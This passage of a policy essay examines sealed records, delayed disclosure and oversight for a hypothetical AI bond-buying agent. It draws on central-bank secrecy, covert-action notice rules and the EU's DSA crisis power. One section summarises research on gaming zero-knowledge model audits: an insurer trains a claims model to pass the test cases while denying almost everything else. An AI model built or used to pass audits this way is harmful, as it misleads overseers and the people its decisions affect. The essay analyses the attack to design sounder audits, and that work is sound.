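A matching code shows that the fund has not changed its record since the announcement, but the record could have been false from the start. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log accurately records what happened.

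The available remedy is for the audit office to compare the 1,300 entries with the exchange's own data on orders and trades. A similar comparison exposed a large gap in California. The Markup reported that agencies there said they had issued 41 warrants of one type between 2018 and 2020, but another count, apparently based on companies' data, was 3,655.

But the exchange receives only the orders, so it can't confirm which posts the agent read, what instruction it had or who approved the operation at 13:52. A news supplier could confirm which articles it sent, but the instruction exists only inside the fund. Matching also fails if both sides agree on a false story. Frankle and colleagues would leave that problem to the trial judge, who could demand the log entries when the police used the data as evidence, but the fund's purchases might never come before a court.

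A commitment also can't show that the operator recorded everything. The fund could keep a perfect record of operation 7 and none of operation 8. It could also commit to three versions of operation 7 and open the most flattering one a year later. Numbering the announcements and allowing only one code per number would prevent the fund from choosing among versions, and a deleted announcement would leave a visible gap in the numbering.

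However, an operation that never received a number leaves no gap. The exchange could act as a gatekeeper, like SAMPL's Enforcer, and reject any order from the fund that lacked a valid number. The fund could then avoid the log only by trading elsewhere, for example by phoning a bond dealer or using another firm's account.

Someone other than the fund also needs to keep the log, because the fund could replace a code posted on its own website. Frankle and colleagues suggest either a group of courts or a single institution such as the Supreme Court. A log kept by one institution would be cheaper to run, but everybody would have to trust that institution not to remove entries.

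Finally, a commitment does not guarantee that the fund will ever open the record. The code doesn't contain the file, so if the fund deletes the file or loses the random number, nobody can recover them. The public would know that the fund had broken its promise, but not what the agent did.

Giving the audit office a copy of both, as in the announcement, guards against this. The office can also recalculate the code the same evening, so the fund can't show the auditors one record and the public another. But the price limit can now leak from two places, and the audit office may be as forgetful as the Houston judges or give in to pressure from the same government. If the key to an encrypted copy were split among three institutions, so that any two could open it, no single one of them could leak the record or block its release.

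Software could also release the record automatically on the date. Panwar and colleagues propose using smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared log, for the step in which watchdog groups ask a judge for the keys to an expired order. Such a program could act on the date, but it couldn't keep the key on a log that everyone can read, so somebody would still have to supply it. The program also couldn't detect that the fund was in the middle of another panic on 12 April 2028.

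Other secrecy laws may forbid the release. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* reports that a US appeals court kept most of the applications for certain gag orders sealed because it treated them as grand jury records. A statute that set a date for unsealing would have to specify which law prevails.

Smith's approach to his own orders seems the most workable. The record would open on a fixed date unless a court extended the seal for another short period, and the court would publish each extension and the reason for it. A forgotten record would then open, whereas in Houston it would have stayed sealed.

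### Sealing the model itself

An operator can use the same tools to prove facts about its AI model while keeping the model secret. The operator commits to the model, then gives an auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passed a test, for example by answering 95% of cases correctly. It can later prove that the same model made a particular decision. This could answer part of the trading firms' objection to Regulation AT, because a supervisor could check some properties of a model without holding a copy that might leak.

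*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious gap in many of these schemes. The proof covers only the test data, and some schemes let the company see that data before it commits to a model.

The main example is an insurer that profits from denying claims. The insurer takes each test case with its correct answer and surrounds it with nearly identical cases, all labelled "deny". It uses this data to train a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree answers the test cases correctly and denies almost everything else. Every proof is valid, because the insurer did train this model and the model did pass the test.

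In one version of the attack, a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. Another version made models look almost perfectly fair between men and women during the audit, though they were almost completely unfair afterwards. Standard statistical tests regularly failed to detect anything wrong with the training data. Most experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

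Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The papers for three of the six don't describe the audit in enough detail to be sure, but they suggest using public test data, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The cryptography was sound in all of them. The designers had proved that a model passed one test, which readers could easily mistake for proof of how it would behave in use.

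The remedy is to change the order of events. The company commits to its model first, the auditor then draws fresh test cases, and only after that does the company produce its proof. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and uses *n* fresh cases. Because a good model can have bad luck, the auditor passes any model whose measured error is no more than *t* + δ, where δ is a small margin. The chance of failing a model whose true error is *t* or less is then at most

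2*e*^(−2*n*δ²)

The same limit applies to the chance of passing a model whose true error is above *t* + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a margin δ of 0.02, the limit is about 0.0007. An auditor who wanted no more than 5% errors would therefore have less than one chance in a thousand of passing a model that was wrong more than 9% of the time.

This works well for insurance claims, because an auditor can collect 10,000 new ones, but bond panics are too rare for that. Past crises are public, so the developer of the fund's agent could prepare for them as the insurer prepared for its test cases. An auditor could simulate new panics and keep them secret until the fund had committed to its model, but the result would depend on how closely the simulations resembled real panics.

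The proof also covers only the version of the model that the fund committed to. If the fund retrains its agent, or the agent keeps learning while it trades, the fund needs a new commitment and a new test with fresh cases.

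## Whether disclosure defeats the measure: evidence from central banks

Sealing part of a record makes sense only if publishing it early would do harm. Supporters of prompt disclosure think it does little to weaken a measure and can even strengthen it, because a panic may ease once everyone knows that a well-funded buyer has stepped in. Supporters of secrecy expect disclosure to make depositors run from a bank that needs help, discourage healthy banks from accepting help that would make them look weak, and let traders profit at the intervener's expense. Central banks have tried both approaches. Nearly all the evidence comes from human decisions rather than those of AI systems, but the harm from a disclosure depends mainly on what others can do with the information.

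### The Bank of England's secret loans

In September 2007 the Bank of England prepared to announce an emergency loan to Northern Rock, a mortgage bank. The news leaked before the announcement, and depositors queued to withdraw their money. The run ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits.

A year later two much larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), ran short of funds after the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Their combined assets were about £2.6 trillion, more than the UK produced in a year, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*. This time the Bank of England lent in secret. *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012) describes the lending in detail. Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, wrote the review for its governing body, the Court, and had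 full access to the Bank's records.

HBOS first drew on the support on 1 October 2008 and RBS on 7 October. The lending peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October. RBS repaid the last of its loans in December and HBOS in January 2009. The Bank disclosed the lending to the public on 24 November 2009, nearly 14 months after the first loan and ten months after the last repayment.

The Bank had to structure the loans carefully to keep them secret. Cash would have appeared in the balance sheet it published every week, so for its sterling support it lent Treasury bills, which the two banks could exchange for cash elsewhere. In return it took mortgages and other loans that were ineligible for its ordinary market-wide operations (Decker and French, 2025). Banks had been borrowing the same kind of Treasury bill under a public scheme since April, so nobody could tell the secret bills from the others. Plenderleith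 calls this "camouflage".

| Who learned of the loans | When |
|---|---|
| The governor, the chancellor and a small committee of the Court | At the time |
| The Bank's external auditors | February 2009 |
| The Court's audit committee | May 2009 |
| The rest of the Court, Parliament and the public | November 2009 |

Some members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know either. From 14 October the Treasury had promised to cover losses on any further lending. Ministers must normally tell Parliament about such a promise, and when they delay doing so, they usually tell the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence. The chancellor, Alistair Darling, chose not to tell the chairs.

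Darling later defended the delay in the Commons, citing the governor's view that the Bank should usually wait until conditions had improved enough to disclose safely (UK Parliament, *Chancellor makes statement on emergency bank loans*, 2009). Plenderleith agreed that secrecy had been right and pointed to the muted market reaction in November 2009.

That reaction shows that disclosure was harmless by then, but not what it would have caused in October 2008. Northern Rock is an imperfect guide too, because depositors learned of its loan through a leak, with no guarantee in place. The Independent argued in 2009 that the Bank could have announced the loans immediately if the government had promised to stand behind both banks. Such a promise was not far-fetched, because the government announced a plan to recapitalise banks on 8 October 2008, a day after the first loan to RBS. However, a full guarantee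 would have covered banks larger than the national economy, and markets might not have believed it.

### Who bore the cost of secrecy

The New Bagehot Project estimates that the government made a profit of about £175 million on the loans. But secrecy may have harmed the shareholders of Lloyds TSB, a healthier bank that had agreed to buy HBOS. HBOS's secret borrowing peaked at £25.4 billion on 13 November 2008. Six days later, Lloyds TSB's shareholders voted for the purchase without knowing about the borrowing.

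George Osborne, then the opposition's finance spokesman, said the shareholders had been misled (City AM, *Darling and Osborne clash on secret loans*), and the MP Michael Fallon made the same complaint (City AM, *Bank gave secret 62bn loan to HBOS and RBS*). Thousands of shareholders later sued Lloyds and its former directors. In November 2019 the High Court found that the document sent to shareholders should have mentioned the emergency support, but it dismissed the claim because they had not proved that the omission caused them a loss.

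Secrecy also seems to have worked best against the people least able to work out the secret for themselves. Prospect's *Mervyn turns a tidy profit* (2009) reported that the announcement outraged MPs but did not surprise people who knew London's money markets.

Plenderleith found that the Bank had no regular procedure for deciding when to disclose, which is the review's most useful finding for anyone designing a sealed record. Officials considered the question at intervals in 2009, but no rule required them to. The Bank and the Treasury have since adopted a procedure for loans that the Treasury insures, and Plenderleith recommended the same for other emergency loans. Section 58 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* also requires the Bank to notify the Treasury when there is a material risk that a situation will call for public funds, but neither the procedure nor the Act's requirement sets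 a date for telling the public.

Some of Plenderleith's other recommendations would make secrecy easier. He advised the Bank to stop publishing its weekly balance sheet at an appropriate time. He also suggested that regulators more fully enforce a rule requiring banks to sell some of their safest assets from time to time, so that sales by a bank in trouble would not stand out. Even so, he doubted that the Bank could keep another operation as secret, because the turmoil of 2008 had done much to hide the loans.

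### Deadlines in law

US law sets dates for disclosure, which the Bank of England left to judgement. During the crisis the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, gave the financial sector more than $1 trillion of assistance. Critics complained that it did so without any input from Congress, although the sum exceeded the bank rescue fund Congress had approved (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Much of the assistance relied on a rarely used emergency power in section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2010 Congress tightened that section through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis.

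Under the current wording, which the Federal Reserve publishes, at least five members of its board must normally vote for an emergency loan programme, and the Treasury secretary must approve it. The programme must be open to a broad group of borrowers. A loan designed to save one named company from bankruptcy, as the loans to HBOS arguably were, would not qualify.

Within seven days of authorising assistance, the board must send a report to one committee in the Senate and one in the House of Representatives. The report must give the reasons for using the power, the recipients, the amount and the main terms, including the expected cost to taxpayers. While the assistance is outstanding, the board must update the committees every 30 days on the collateral, the income and the expected cost. An earlier rule from 2008, which GovInfo reproduces, required updates only every 60 days.

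The Fed's chair can ask in writing to keep confidential the borrowers' names, how much each one borrowed and details that identify their collateral. Only the chairs or the senior opposition members of the two committees may then see those details, so the full report may reach no more than four people. The items the chair can withhold do not include the reasons for the loan or its general terms, so Congress as a whole learns that the Fed has lent, and why, long before it learns who borrowed.

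Section 11(s) of the same Act sets when the rest must be made public. For an emergency programme, the board must publish each borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate and the type of collateral one year after the programme's authorisation ends. The Fed can't delay this indefinitely by leaving an idle programme open, because the law treats a programme as ended 24 months after its last loan. The board must therefore publish the names within three years of that loan.

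A different timetable applies to loans from the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for lending to banks, and to the Fed's purchases and sales in the open market. The board must disclose these deals on the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter in which they took place, a delay of about 24 to 27 months. If a bank borrowed on 10 March 2026, the public would learn its name on 31 March 2028.

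The Fed chair may publish the details earlier if that would serve the public interest without making the programme less effective, but cannot delay publication. Until then, the details are exempt from freedom of information requests. In April 2020 the Fed chose to name borrowers every month in the pandemic programmes that used money from the CARES Act, the government's relief package, but withheld the names in some programmes for financial firms. So it treated naming some borrowers as riskier than naming others.

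EU law puts the duty to disclose central bank help on the bank that receives it. Under the general rule in Article 17, a company with listed securities must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, and may delay only under strict conditions (Annunziata, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Abuse Regulation*). Article 17(5) adds an exception for banks and other financial institutions, and expressly mentions a temporary need for help from a central bank.

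A bank may use the exception if disclosure could endanger both its own stability and that of the financial system, if delay is in the public interest, and if it can keep the information confidential. The supervisor must also consent, and must check at least weekly that these conditions still hold. If a sufficiently accurate rumour circulates, the bank must publish as soon as possible.

| | Who learns early | When the public learns the details |
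|---|---|---|
| UK loans of 2008 | The chancellor and a few directors of the Bank | When the Bank judged it safe, after nearly 14 months |
| US emergency programmes | Two committees within 7 days, though possibly only their leaders learn the names | One year after the programme ends |
| US discount window | Section 11(s) requires no earlier report | About 24 to 27 months after the loan |
| EU bank under Article 17(5) | The supervisor, before the delay begins | When the conditions no longer hold, which the supervisor checks weekly |

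Under the American rule, a record can't stay secret because someone forgot about it, as it could under the Bank of England's approach and the sealed court orders in Houston. But a name may come out too early in a long crisis, or stay secret after the danger has passed. The EU's weekly check adapts better to events and suits secrets that should last days or weeks. For an AI agent's records, a legislator could set a fixed release date, as Smith did in Houston, and add regular reviews that can bring it forward.

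### Do banks suffer when the public learns their names?

Economists use the word stigma for the damage a bank expects if others learn that it borrowed from the central bank. If stigma is strong, banks that need money will not borrow and the lending programme will fail, however generous its terms.

Armantier and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, measured how much US banks would pay to avoid the Federal Reserve's discount window. From December 2007 the Fed also auctioned loans to the same banks against the same collateral. Banks that bid above the window's posted rate could have borrowed more cheaply from the window. The premium they offered averaged about 0.44 percentage points, and about 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, 0.44 points is roughly $340,000.

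Advocates of secrecy often cite this result, but the Fed was not publishing borrowers' names at the time. The banks were paying to avoid being found out by rivals and lenders, who could try to use the weekly totals for each region to guess which banks had borrowed. So the study shows that stigma was costly even under official secrecy, but it doesn't measure how much publishing names would have added to that cost.

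An episode from the Great Depression gives more direct evidence on that question. In 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government lender, was making secret loans to banks. That August, Congress began releasing partial lists of the borrowers, and newspapers printed them. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil 2018) compared the listed banks with borrowers that were not listed. The listed banks lost roughly 5% to 7% more of their deposits. Because both groups had borrowed, the difference is more likely to come from the publicity than from the weakness that led them to borrow. However, the United States had no federal deposit insurance in 1932, and insured depositors today have much less reason to run.

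Kleymenova studied late publication in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (2016). In March 2011, after news organisations had won a court case, the Fed had to name the banks that had used the discount window during the crisis. Kleymenova found that the disclosures lowered the banks' cost of capital, which suggests that investors were more reassured than alarmed. But the banks then held more cash and similar assets and took fewer risks, apparently to avoid needing the window again.

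That last finding matters for any rule with a fixed delay, because a bank that expects publication in two years may still refuse help today, even though publication that late no longer starts a run. This reluctance also seems hard to undo. In a more recent laboratory study, *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt (2024) found that once participants saw using a lending facility as a sign of weakness, it was difficult to change their minds.

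Gorton and Ordoñez also make a theoretical case for hiding borrowers' names in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (2020). They model a crisis in which the central bank lends good assets to weak banks without saying which ones. Depositors know about the lending, so they have more confidence in the average bank, and they can't identify a weak one to run from. In this model, the measure works only if the central bank announces the programme and keeps the names secret.

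### Purchases that central banks announced or hid

Loans help a particular bank, whereas the hypothetical fund's bond purchases are closer to currency intervention, in which a government or central bank buys or sells currencies to influence the exchange rate.

Japan discloses its currency interventions in stages. At the end of each month the finance ministry publishes the total it spent, and once a quarter it publishes the amount for each day. When the yen jumped on 29 April and again on 1 May 2024, officials declined to say whether they had intervened. On 31 May the ministry published a total of 9.79 trillion yen, and in August it reported spending 5.92 trillion on the first day and 3.87 trillion on the second.

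By then traders had a good idea of the figures. Within about a day of each intervention, analysts had used the Bank of Japan's cash forecasts to estimate that the ministry had spent up to about 5.5 trillion yen on the first and 3.7 trillion yen on the second. As with the Bank of England's weekly balance sheet, routine data from another source revealed much of what the government was withholding. *Foreign Exchange Intervention* (Fratzscher, Heidland and colleagues, 2023) uses news reports to build a database of monthly interventions in 49 countries, including countries that publish no intervention data.

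Bhattacharya and Weller's *The Advantage to Hiding One's Hand* (1997) models why a government might hide purchases that are meant to influence traders. In the model, only the central bank knows its exchange-rate target, while speculators have their own information about where the rate is heading. Under some conditions, the bank does better if it keeps the target secret.

Secrecy can help the bank in such a market. Suppose that the bank buys 60 units of a currency and well-informed traders buy 40. Someone who sees purchases of 100 may conclude that the traders have very good news, and may buy too. Someone who knows the bank's target can work out that much of the buying came from the bank, and will infer less good news from the total. The bank's advantage therefore comes partly from other people's mistakes, which makes it a weak justification for secrecy in a public body that owes those people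 a duty.

The broadest evidence favours announcing interventions. In *When Is Foreign Exchange Intervention Effective?* (2019), Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues used daily data, much of it confidential, on interventions in 33 countries from 1995 to 2011. By some measures, more than 80% of the interventions succeeded. Intervention generally worked well when a government only wanted to smooth the exchange rate. Success in moving the level of a freely floating rate depended on large purchases and on making the intervention public and explaining it.

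Governments chose which interventions to announce, so this is not an experiment. They may have announced the ones they expected to succeed and kept quiet about the doubtful ones, which would make announcements look more effective than they are. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that announcing a measure usually defeats it.

The Bank of England's bond purchases of 2022 are the closest real parallel to the fund's. On 28 September, after a sharp fall in the price of long-term government bonds had forced pension funds to sell, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion a day until 14 October. The yield on 30-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by about one percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion in total, though its original limits allowed £65 billion. It had announced in advance the purchases, their maximum size and their end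 date, but not the prices it would accept, and it rejected many offers.

Prices came under pressure again in the second week, so the announcement did not fully solve the problem. The published end date may have given some sellers a reason to hurry. But the Bank bought far less than it had said it might, which suggests that the promise itself helped support prices. Similarly, corporate bond prices began to recover in March 2020 after the Fed announced that it would buy such bonds, weeks before it bought any.

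### Trading ahead of a detected order

Other traders can also detect an intervention that was never announced. AFM describes how a large buy order creates a recognisable pattern, such as steady buying or a price that drifts upwards as the order goes through. A self-learning algorithm may discover that it can profit by buying as soon as it recognises this pattern and selling at the higher price once the large investor has finished. Unlike traditional front-running, in which a broker exploits knowledge of a client's order, this strategy doesn't depend on inside information.

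The fund's agent would be easy to exploit because it only buys, sending an order of about EUR 300,000 every 1.8 seconds. Suppose another algorithm detects the pattern after 130 orders, or four minutes, when the fund still has EUR 360 million to spend. If that algorithm's purchases raise the average price of the remaining bonds from 96.20 to 96.40, the fund pays about EUR 750,000 more for them.

Whether that defeats the measure depends on the fund's aim. A pension fund that wants to buy cheaply loses money to the algorithm. The stabilisation fund wants prices to stop falling, so other buyers help it as long as they hold the bonds. But if they sell the bonds back to the fund a few minutes later, taxpayers have paid for a recovery that does not last. This difference in aims also explains how an announcement can strengthen a currency intervention but ruin an ordinary investor's trade.

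AFM expects large investors to protect themselves by splitting orders into smaller pieces, spreading them over several trading venues, or moving to less transparent venues such as dark pools, where traders can't see each other's orders. It describes both the threat and the response as risks but measures neither, so its account doesn't show that rivals' algorithms can already detect every large order. It also warns that systems which randomise their timing or spread activity across venues are harder to monitor for abuse. A fund that disguised its orders would therefore need to give the supervisor a full log so that the supervisor could still see its trading.

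If fast traders can recognise the fund in four minutes, secrecy mostly keeps the information from the insurer and other slow sellers. An announcement at 14:00 gives everyone the same information. The better algorithms become at recognising the fund from its trades, the less it gains by not announcing that it is in the market.

### What others could do with each detail

The central bank evidence concerns several separate facts about an intervention: that it happened, who intervened, who was helped, how large the operation was, and what rule the intervener uses to decide. Arguments about disclosure often treat these facts as a single secret.

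| Detail | How others could exploit it | What the evidence suggests for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Sellers wait for a better price; other traders buy first | Announce it at once, because public purchases have often worked better |
| The intervener | Traders judge how much money it has and how long it will stay | Announce it with the act, since its resources make the promise credible |
| Those it helps | Depositors and lenders run from them | Delay the names if the fund rescues particular firms |
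| The size | Traders wait until the money runs out, or buy ahead of what remains | Publish a large maximum or a later total, but no running balance |
| The decision rule | Traders trigger purchases deliberately or hold out for the highest price | Seal it for as long as the agent uses it |

Knowing who is intervening can reassure people only if they trust the intervener. A notice from the Bank of England is reassuring because the Bank can create the money it spends. A hypothetical fund with EUR 500 million to spend that day cannot create money, and revealing such a small budget might make the panic worse. For a weaker operator, there is therefore still a good case for announcing the intervention, but a poor one for publishing its size immediately.

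In the example, the fund buys government bonds from whoever offers them, so the names of those it helps don't matter much. They would matter a great deal if the fund bought the bonds of one struggling company, because anyone could read the purchase as a sign of trouble. The evidence on stigma would then apply, and companies would probably avoid the fund's help if they thought it would be disclosed too soon.

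The decision rule is the most dangerous detail to publish, and here an AI agent differs from a central banker. If every seller had known that the agent would pay up to 96.50, the fund could have paid about EUR 1.25 million more for its bonds. It would be worse if traders knew what triggers the agent to buy. If it started to buy whenever prices fell by 2% in half an hour, a trader with a large holding could sell part of it to cause the fall, then sell the rest to the fund.

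A human official who notices this can refuse to buy, but an agent that repeats the same behaviour under the same conditions will buy each time unless somebody has built in a check. Rivals could also learn the rule without a leak, by placing small orders and watching how the agent responds. So an operator should not rely on a seal to protect an agent that it reuses for years.

This affects the choice of release date. Section 11(s) counts the delay from the end of a lending programme, because the details remain sensitive while the programme is open. The fund could likewise release a decision rule one year after retiring the version of the agent that used it. It would need an equivalent of the American 24-month provision, or it could keep a rule secret for ever by never formally retiring that version.

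Evidence from central banks is less helpful for the platform in the example than for the fund. Nobody can buy ahead of a decision to demote a post, and an author has no depositors who might run. The platform's decision rule is as exploitable as the fund's, but telling an author that a post has lost reach reveals little of that rule, and telling readers that the platform is reducing the spread of one rumour reveals even less. Such a notice might draw more attention to the rumour, but evidence from bank loans and currency purchases can't show whether it would.

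## Whether secret measures can be overseen: evidence from emergency powers

If the stabilisation fund seals its record for a year, someone with the power to stop the fund has to read the record before the year ends. Legislatures often give this kind of oversight to a few people. US rules on emergency lending, for example, can at first limit disclosure of borrowers' names to four members of Congress.

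Supporters of confidential notice say that a few informed overseers can object before a measure does harm, and that officials take more care when they expect an outsider to read their reasons. Critics say that an overseer who can't consult an expert, warn colleagues or speak in public has few ways to object. If the measure later causes a scandal, the government can also say that the overseers knew about it and did nothing.

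Governments have had to report on emergency and secret powers for decades, so there is some evidence on whether secret measures can be overseen. Human rights treaties require notice to other governments, US law requires notice of covert action to a few legislators, and the EU's crisis rules for platforms require notice to the public.

### Suspending rights by notice

Human rights treaties let a government suspend some rights in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the emergency must threaten the life of the nation and the government must officially proclaim it. The government must then "immediately" inform the treaty's other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must notify them again when the suspension ends.

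Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers war and other emergencies that threaten the life of the nation. A government that uses it must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, "fully informed" of its measures and its reasons, but the article sets no deadline. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a notice that arrived 12 days after the measures took effect. In a 1969 case against Greece, the body that then examined complaints objected that the military government had taken more than four months to give its reasons.

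The UN and the Council of Europe publish the derogation notices they receive, so a derogation is more like the fund's 14:00 announcement than a confidential briefing.

A European government that files no notice of an emergency generally can't rely on that emergency before the European Court of Human Rights. Russia filed none for the war in Chechnya, so in *Isayeva v Russia* (2005) the court judged the bombing of a village by the ordinary rules. In *Sakık v Turkey* (1997), the court refused to apply Turkey's notice to people whom the police had detained in Ankara, because the notice named only provinces in the south-east.

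The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, is more lenient. In a 1981 case against Uruguay, it said that a government's right to derogate might not depend on formal notice, but that the government must still justify its measures with facts. The committee can't impose a penalty either.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested both treaties. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted more than 100 countries that declared an emergency. Only 10 of the Council of Europe's 47 members and roughly 20 of the 173 states bound by the ICCPR filed derogations. In April 2020 the UN committee complained that several governments had not notified anyone of measures that seriously affected rights.

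Some of the notices that did arrive were late or vague. Serbia declared its emergency on 15 March 2020 and notified the Council of Europe about three weeks later. Neither its notice nor Romania's first one listed the convention articles that the government was suspending.

The 37 European governments that filed nothing did not necessarily break the rules. Both treaties let governments limit movement and assembly to protect public health without derogating, if the limits are proportionate, and many governments thought their lockdowns qualified. But this left each government to decide for itself whether it owed a notice, and one that wanted to avoid attention had a respectable legal argument for not filing.

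In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), a study of derogations from 1976 to 2007, Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to derogate. They suggest that such governments file notices partly to show their own voters and judges that the measures are lawful and temporary. If so, the duty to file notices works best on governments that already face other checks. A fund that answers to an active audit office and a critical press would probably announce its purchases anyway, so a disclosure rule has to be written for funds without that scrutiny.

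### Telling eight members of Congress

Section 3093 of title 50 of the US Code sets the reporting rules for covert action, which it defines as US government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role becoming apparent. The definition excludes traditional military, diplomatic and law enforcement activities. The section also bars covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

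Before a covert action starts, the president must sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies involved and say whether the action will use outsiders. If there is no time to write a finding, officials must record the decision when it is made and turn that record into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding can't approve an action that has already happened.

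The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each committee. If the president gives no prior notice, he or she must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

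The section sets no penalty for notifying Congress late, but a companion section forbids agencies to spend money on a covert action without a recorded finding.

The full committees provide the strongest evidence that confidential notice can work. In 1982, members who had learned in secret briefings about US support for rebels in Nicaragua limited that support in the classified part of an intelligence bill. Congress then adopted the limit publicly as the Boland Amendment. The committees could do this because they had staff, met regularly and helped decide the CIA's budget.

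But notifying a committee does not ensure that its members understand what they are told. In 1984 the CIA's director mentioned the mining of Nicaraguan harbours in a single sentence of a long briefing. Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate committee, wrote an angry letter when he later realised what the agency had done.

The deadline failed badly in the Iran-Contra affair. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding that approved arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The law already required timely notice, but Justice Department lawyers concluded that "timely" left the president almost complete discretion. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring written findings and banning retroactive ones, but it kept the word "timely".

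Limited notice has drawn a different complaint, that legislators can't properly assess what they are told. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing about the National Security Agency's surveillance of Americans without warrants. That evening he wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that he could not fully evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult staff or counsel. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. The programme continued, and the public saw the letter only after *The New York Times* exposed the surveillance in December 2005.

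It was also doubtful that this kind of notice was lawful. Congress had allowed the White House to limit notice to eight people for covert action, but the surveillance was intelligence collection.

Overseers and agencies have even disagreed about whether briefings took place. In 2009 the CIA listed four dates on which it said it had briefed Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about its interrogation programme. Graham checked his daily notebooks and found that three of the briefings had never happened, and the CIA conceded that he was right.

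Congress tightened the rules in 2010. A president who notifies only the eight leaders must now tell all members of the two committees that the notice exists and describe it in general terms, though most of its contents can stay secret. After 180 days, the president must either give them access to the finding or explain in writing why not. The president must also keep a record of who received notice and when.

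Outsiders cannot tell how well presidents have followed these rules, because the findings and the records of notice are classified. The known disputes support the critics where a few leaders received notice, and the supporters where notice went to a committee with staff and influence over funding.

For the invented fund, the audit office would therefore need, besides a copy of the record, people who can read a decision log and the power to suspend the agent. It should also be able to say publicly that it objects to operation 7, without giving details. A speculator would learn very little from such a statement. The same option would have let Rockefeller make his objection public instead of putting it in an envelope.

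### The EU's crisis power over platforms

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act gives the European Commission an emergency power over very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The power applies when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA* reproduces the article in full.

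The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission may then require a platform to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, choose and take measures against it, and report on those measures and their effects.

The Commission must publish its decision "without undue delay". The required actions may last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the Board recommends it. While they last, the Commission reports to the Board at least once a month. It must report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments every year after such a decision, and in any event three months after the crisis ends.

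Article 36 sets no penalty. Other parts of the Act allow the Commission to fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its obligations. If the Commission published late, nobody could fine it, and the remedy would be a complaint to the EU's courts or pressure from Parliament.

This power would be poorly suited to the 40-minute bond panic. A fall in bond prices isn't obviously a threat to public security or health. The panic would also be over before the European Board for Digital Services could recommend anything. The Board meets roughly every two months and holds other meetings online when necessary, according to its *Annual Work Plan*.

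### A crisis handled without Article 36

As of November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 36. It would have had to publish any decision, and none has been found. During a crisis that summer, it took other action instead.

At the end of July 2026, tens of thousands of people tried to cross from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish enclave on the North African coast, and dozens drowned. The Brussels Times' *Ceuta* reports that officials partly blamed a social media rumour that anyone who reached Ceuta could easily travel on into Europe. The Commission brought Meta, TikTok and fact-checkers together. By 10 August, the two companies had activated their own crisis protocols and were taking reports directly from fact-checkers who knew the area.

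A Commission spokesperson said the arrangement was based on the voluntary code on disinformation under the Digital Services Act. In EFE's *Bruselas reconoce que su ley digital no cubre los bulos*, the Commission added that platforms decide whether to remove content and that the Act did not cover content from Morocco. Spain had not formally asked for more help under the Act.

Officials were due to consider other tools under the Act on 13 August. Europa Press' *Bruselas coordina con los Veintisiete la actuación frente a la desinformación* (2026) reports that the Commission coordinated its response with all 27 member states that day. InfoCom's *Οι βασικοί άξονες συζήτησης της 20ης συνεδρίασης του Ευρωπαϊκού Συμβουλίου Ψηφιακών Υπηρεσιών* (2026), an account of the Board's September meeting, mentions elections, child safety and a shopping platform, but no recommendation to use Article 36.

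TikTok told EFE that it stops recommending unverified content in its main feed while fact-checkers review it, which is very close to what the invented platform did to the 2,100 posts. If the Commission had ordered this under Article 36, it would have had to publish the decision, limit how long the measure lasted and report to Parliament. None of these duties applied because the companies acted voluntarily. This let them act quickly, which mattered while people were drowning, but it left press statements as the main public record.

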